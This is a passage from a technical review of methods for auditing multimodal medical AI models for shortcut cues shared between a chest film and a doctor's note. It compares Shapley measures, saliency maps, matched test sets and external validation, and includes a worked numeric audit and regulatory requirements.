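The table assumes 80%-accurate readings, a model that combines them correctly, and pneumonia in 10% of patients. Removing the cue from the film lowers the estimated probability of pneumonia from 27% to 19%, while reversing the cue lowers it to 10% because the two readings cancel. The difference between removing and reversing is greater when the readings are more accurate. If each is right 99% of the time, removing one lowers the log evidence from 1.39 to 1.35, but reversing one lowers it to 0.

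Reversing the cue in only one input can miss a shortcut, because a model that predicts pneumonia whenever either input suggests the bedside machine would not change its prediction until the auditor reversed both. Reversing one input also makes the two contradict each other, which is rare in training data, so the model may respond erratically. The auditor therefore needs a control, such as another film from the same type of machine or an equally large but irrelevant edit to the note. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as controls when they swapped side markers.

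### Measures of contribution and interaction

Several measures try to divide a model's performance fairly between its inputs. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages what a player adds to every possible team. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, apply it to modalities. If *V* is the model's performance with the inputs in brackets, and *V*(0) is its performance with neither, the film's contribution is

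½ [*V*(film, note) − *V*(note) + *V*(film) − *V*(0)]

In the bedside machine example, *V* can be the log evidence from positive readings. The film's contribution is then ½ [(1.18 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0)] = 0.59. The note contributes the same amount, and the two add up to the full 1.18. If both inputs identify the machine perfectly, each contributes 0.69 by this measure, even though removing either one alone leaves *V* unchanged.

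A second formula measures how the inputs interact:

*V*(film, note) − *V*(film) − *V*(note) + *V*(0)

A positive result means the inputs achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, and a negative result means they overlap. The 80%-accurate readings give −0.33 and the perfect ones −1.39. The formulas, applied to the hip study's AUCs with 0.5 for guessing, give contributions of 0.14 for the image and 0.25 for the process variables, and an interaction of −0.28.

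A negative interaction is a reason to look further, but it does not show what information the film and note share, since a film that shows pneumonia and a note that describes a cough and fever would also overlap. To test for the machine's effect specifically, the auditor has to calculate the formulas with the machine's traces removed, rather than the whole film or note.

An interaction of zero does not rule out double counting. The late-fusion rule that counts the machine twice adds its two scores, so its interaction is exactly zero on the logarithmic scale. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) reports evidence that models of brain-tumour survival combine their inputs additively. That pattern is consistent with both independent evidence and double counting.

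The result also depends on whether the auditor retrains the model. *Lluna* (2026), which presents a method for handling missing modalities, calculates Shapley values for one fixed model and notes that they do not measure the effect of retraining without an input. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each combination of inputs. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the machine from the film and ignores the note, as modality competition predicts. The fixed-model method attributes the prediction entirely to the film and finds no interaction. If the developer then cleans the films and retrains, the network can learn the same cue from the notes. Training a model on each input separately would have revealed this risk.

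#### Comparing the measures on data with a known answer

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) compares four interaction measures on artificial datasets in which the researchers controlled where the information lay. InterSHAP, the paper's own measure, is the share of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions. The EMAP gap compares a model with a version of it that can only add up each modality's separate contribution. SHAPE uses the interaction formula above, and the fourth measure, synergy, is explained below.

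| Measure | One input has all the information | The answer requires both inputs | Both inputs have the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% |
| Synergy | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| EMAP gap | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 |
| SHAPE | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 |

The last column is the closest to a shared cue, and only SHAPE's value there is clearly distinctive. SHAPE's formula should give a large negative number in this case. If a network scores nearly 100% with both inputs or with either one, and guessing scores 50%, the result is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50. Wenderoth and colleagues instead attribute SHAPE's disagreement with the other measures to how it masks inputs and sets baseline values. SHAPE was less accurate when one input had all the information, where it gave 16.5 instead of a value near zero.

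InterSHAP cannot distinguish overlap between inputs from cooperation because it takes absolute values. On the log-evidence scale, it gives an interaction share of 33% when each of two inputs identifies the machine perfectly on its own (overlap), and also when two inputs are worth 1 unit each alone but 3 units together (cooperation). On random data with nothing to learn, it gave 57.8%. In models that predicted death from MIMIC records, it attributed 11% to 12% of behaviour to interactions, but the true figure for those data is unknown.

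*MM-SHAP* (2022) also uses Shapley values, to measure the share of a prediction that comes from each modality. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) says that MM-SHAP discards the direction of each contribution and any interaction between modalities. A 50–50 split could therefore come from a model that uses two independent signs of disease or from one that uses the same cue from both modalities.

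#### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses partial information decomposition to divide the information that two inputs provide about a label into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either input; any information unique to the first input; any unique to the second; and synergistic information, which emerges only from the two together. The redundant part measures overlap directly. An older measure equals redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero can mean that there is neither or equal amounts of both.

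This decomposition can mislabel a shared cue, even though it seems ideal for finding one. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia. One 80%-accurate reading of the machine provides 0.096 bits of information about the diagnosis, and two together provide 0.145 bits. Because both readings are related to the diagnosis in the same way, the definition assigns neither any unique information. It classes 0.096 bits as redundant and the other 0.049 as synergistic. The second reading only makes it more certain which machine was used, but an auditor who sees synergy might think the model has combined the film and the note to learn something new about the lungs.

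Amit and colleagues turn the decomposition into a contribution score by dividing each input's unique information by the total unique information. This leaves out everything the inputs share. If the film and the note share 0.3 bits and only the note has unique information, 0.01 bits, the note's score is 100%.

### Explanations as detectors

Saliency maps and similar explanations appeal to auditors because they do not require retraining. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared three kinds of explanation on networks they had trained to rely on a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The first kind, which included four methods, maps influential pixels. The second, TCAV, tests whether a concept chosen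 by the user affects the output. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

The researchers scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the cue, where 1 means identical. For tagged hand X-rays, the four kinds of map scored 0.65 to 0.81, so they highlighted the visible tag. But maps from networks that did not rely on the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61, which makes false alarms likely. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

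In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model that classified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation provided | Participants not warned about cues | Participants warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
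| None | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty models. The explanations made unwarned participants slightly more cautious. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a statistical test for suspicious regions that doesn't require annotations of the cue. The test could help find a marker or a drain, but a map of the film cannot show that the note repeats the same cue.

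In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps more safely, to suggest cues that they then tested by editing X-rays. They recommend requiring explanations before a model is used clinically. Adebayo's results support using saliency maps to generate suspicions, but also show why a clean map shouldn't be treated as proof that a model is sound.

### Matched patients and new hospitals

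A matched test set works well when several inputs reveal the same cue, because it changes which patients are in the test and leaves each patient's inputs intact. If sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have a bedside X-ray, recognising the X-ray machine cannot help the model rank them. The auditor does not need to know which pixels or words reveal the cue.

However, the auditor needs a record of the machine used. Matching also requires sick and healthy patients with the same value of the cue. No such patients existed in the COVID-19 collection where every positive film came from one source and every negative film from another. The same problem arises when a note states the diagnosis, since healthy patients have no equivalent note.

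External validation tests the model at another hospital and requires no list of suspected cues, but the result is harder to interpret. A model that relies on a shortcut can stay accurate if both hospitals share the practice that creates it, as with patient positioning in the COVID-19 study.

A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on 22,004 films from the NIH. For fluid around the lungs, networks trained on films with the whole lung area blacked out had AUCs of at least 0.85 on similarly masked Spanish films but only 0.58 on the NIH films. This drop is consistent with a shortcut failing to transfer, but networks trained only on the area inside the exact outline of the lungs did no better on the NIH films, at 0.53. Networks trained on full films reached 0.72. All the NIH films were unmasked, so the networks trained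 on masked films faced a type of picture they had never seen. The drop in performance alone therefore could not show whether a network had relied on a shortcut outside the lungs.

### The audits compared

The table shows whether each audit would reveal that a model relies on a cue available in both image and text. Its columns are the three routes described at the start. "Experiment" means a study has tested the audit on a comparable cue, usually in a model with only one input. "Reasoning" means the verdict follows from how the audit works.

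| Audit | Common cause | Carried from one input to the other | Learned from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Unlikely if the trace is diffuse (experiment) | Partly, if lettering is visible (experiment) | Unlikely if the trace is diffuse (reasoning) |
| Removing the cue from one input | No, if the other input fully repeats it (reasoning) | Partly, but underestimates reliance (experiment) | Only if removed from the film (reasoning) |
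| Removing the cue from both inputs | Yes, if every trace is removed (reasoning) | Yes, if every copy is removed (reasoning) | Yes (experiment, everyday photographs) |
| Label-controlled swaps | Only if replacements match on the cue (reasoning) | Only if replacements match on the cue (reasoning) | Only if replacements match on the cue (reasoning) |
| Matched test sets | Yes, if the cue is on record (experiment) | No, if the text states the diagnosis (reasoning) | Yes, if the cue is on record (reasoning) |
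| Dataset screening | Finds the risk, not the use (experiment) | Finds the risk, not the use (experiment) | Finds the risk, not the use (reasoning) |
| Embedding probes | Find the cue, not its use (experiment) | Find the cue, not its use (reasoning) | Find the cue, not its use (experiment, everyday photographs) |
| External validation | Only if the new site's habits differ (experiment) | Misses text that gives the answer at both sites (reasoning) | Only if the new site's habits differ (reasoning) |

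Two of these verdicts come from experiments with both images and text. The numbers planted in Bleeker's photographs and captions became obvious only because the researchers removed them from both. In the study of lesion captions, other words partly made up for a deleted size word. Nataraj and colleagues caution that screening captions without the images gives only a lower bound on the available information and does not prove that a model uses it.

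The strongest tests are matching patients, which fails if nobody recorded the cue, and removing the cue from both inputs, which fails if the auditor overlooks a trace of it. This ranking depends largely on reasoning, because a direct comparison of all eight audits on one clinical model that combines images and text is hard to find.

### A worked audit

Suppose a model is trained to detect pneumonia from a chest film and a doctor's note, and one in ten patients has pneumonia. From each input, the model infers which machine took the film, with 80% accuracy. It also uses a genuine sign of disease that appears in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 15% of the others. These numbers are invented. The two inferences and the sign are assumed to be independent given the machine and the disease.

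The auditor starts by asking radiographers and ward staff how patients come to be X-rayed, then lists each suspected cue and where it could appear. The bedside machine shows up in the film's geometry, the printed lettering and the word "portable". The department may appear in the lettering, a ward name or the note's template. The list should also state which uses of a cue are legitimate, such as allowing for the machine when judging heart size.

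The next audit screens the dataset. Knowing the machine removes 0.10 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about pneumonia. As calculated earlier, the film and the note each contain 0.18 bits of information about the machine, so cleaning only one would leave the cue in the other.

The auditor then trains probes to identify the machine from the model's representations of the film, the note and the two combined. If the probes succeed, the machine remains a possible shortcut, but the auditor should test it even if they fail, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complex form.

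The remaining tests measure performance. When the auditor removes a reading, the model treats it as providing no information.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original patients and inputs | 0.88 |
| Machine's traces removed from the film | 0.86 |
| Machine's traces removed from the note | 0.86 |
| Machine's traces removed from both | 0.80 |
| Patients matched on the machine | 0.80 |
| New hospital with the same habits | 0.88 |
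| New hospital where every film is a bedside film | 0.80 |

Removing the traces from either input alone lowers the AUC by only 0.02, which an auditor might dismiss. Removing them from both lowers it by 0.08, to the level the genuine sign achieves by itself. Matching gives the same result without editing the inputs. An auditor who tested only at the first new hospital would be wrongly reassured, because the problem shows up at the second.

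The auditor should also compare predicted and actual risks at the second hospital, where the model's average prediction is 17% but only 10% of patients have pneumonia. A developer who looked only at the AUC of 0.80 could miss this overestimate.

Matching and removal would not agree so neatly in real results. If matching lowers the AUC but removal does not, the auditor may have missed a trace of the cue, or matching on the machine may also have balanced the severity of illness. If removal lowers it but matching does not, the edits may have damaged real signs of disease. Repeating the removal with control edits, and matching on severity as well, would help separate these explanations.

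If the tests confirm the shortcut, the developer can balance the training data so that sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have a bedside film. The auditor then has to repeat the whole sequence on the retrained model, because it may have switched to another cue, such as the department.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask

Official texts ask developers to consider confounding but leave the choice of test largely to them. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), a set of principles from the American, Canadian and British regulators, asks that test plans consider potential confounding factors. It also asks developers to address any dependence between training and test data that arises from patients, sites or data acquisition. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely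 to affect health and safety. Neither text prescribes a test for a cue that several inputs share.

Under the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2020), researchers should describe any sensitivity analysis, any testing on external data and how they validated explanations such as saliency maps. They could satisfy all three items without changing the image and the text together.

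Many developers report less than this. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 large biomedical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. As evidence of robustness, developers most often reported consistent performance across several datasets, which they did for 33.3% of the models. Only 9.8% had results from external sites.

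Xian and colleagues propose that developers list the conditions under which a model must keep working for each task, then test each one. Their example for a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans has ten items, including scanners from the four leading vendors, common imaging artefacts and typing errors in the instructions. None of the items varies the same cue in both the scan and the text. A developer could add an eleventh item that changes the scanner's traces in the image alone, in the text alone and in both.
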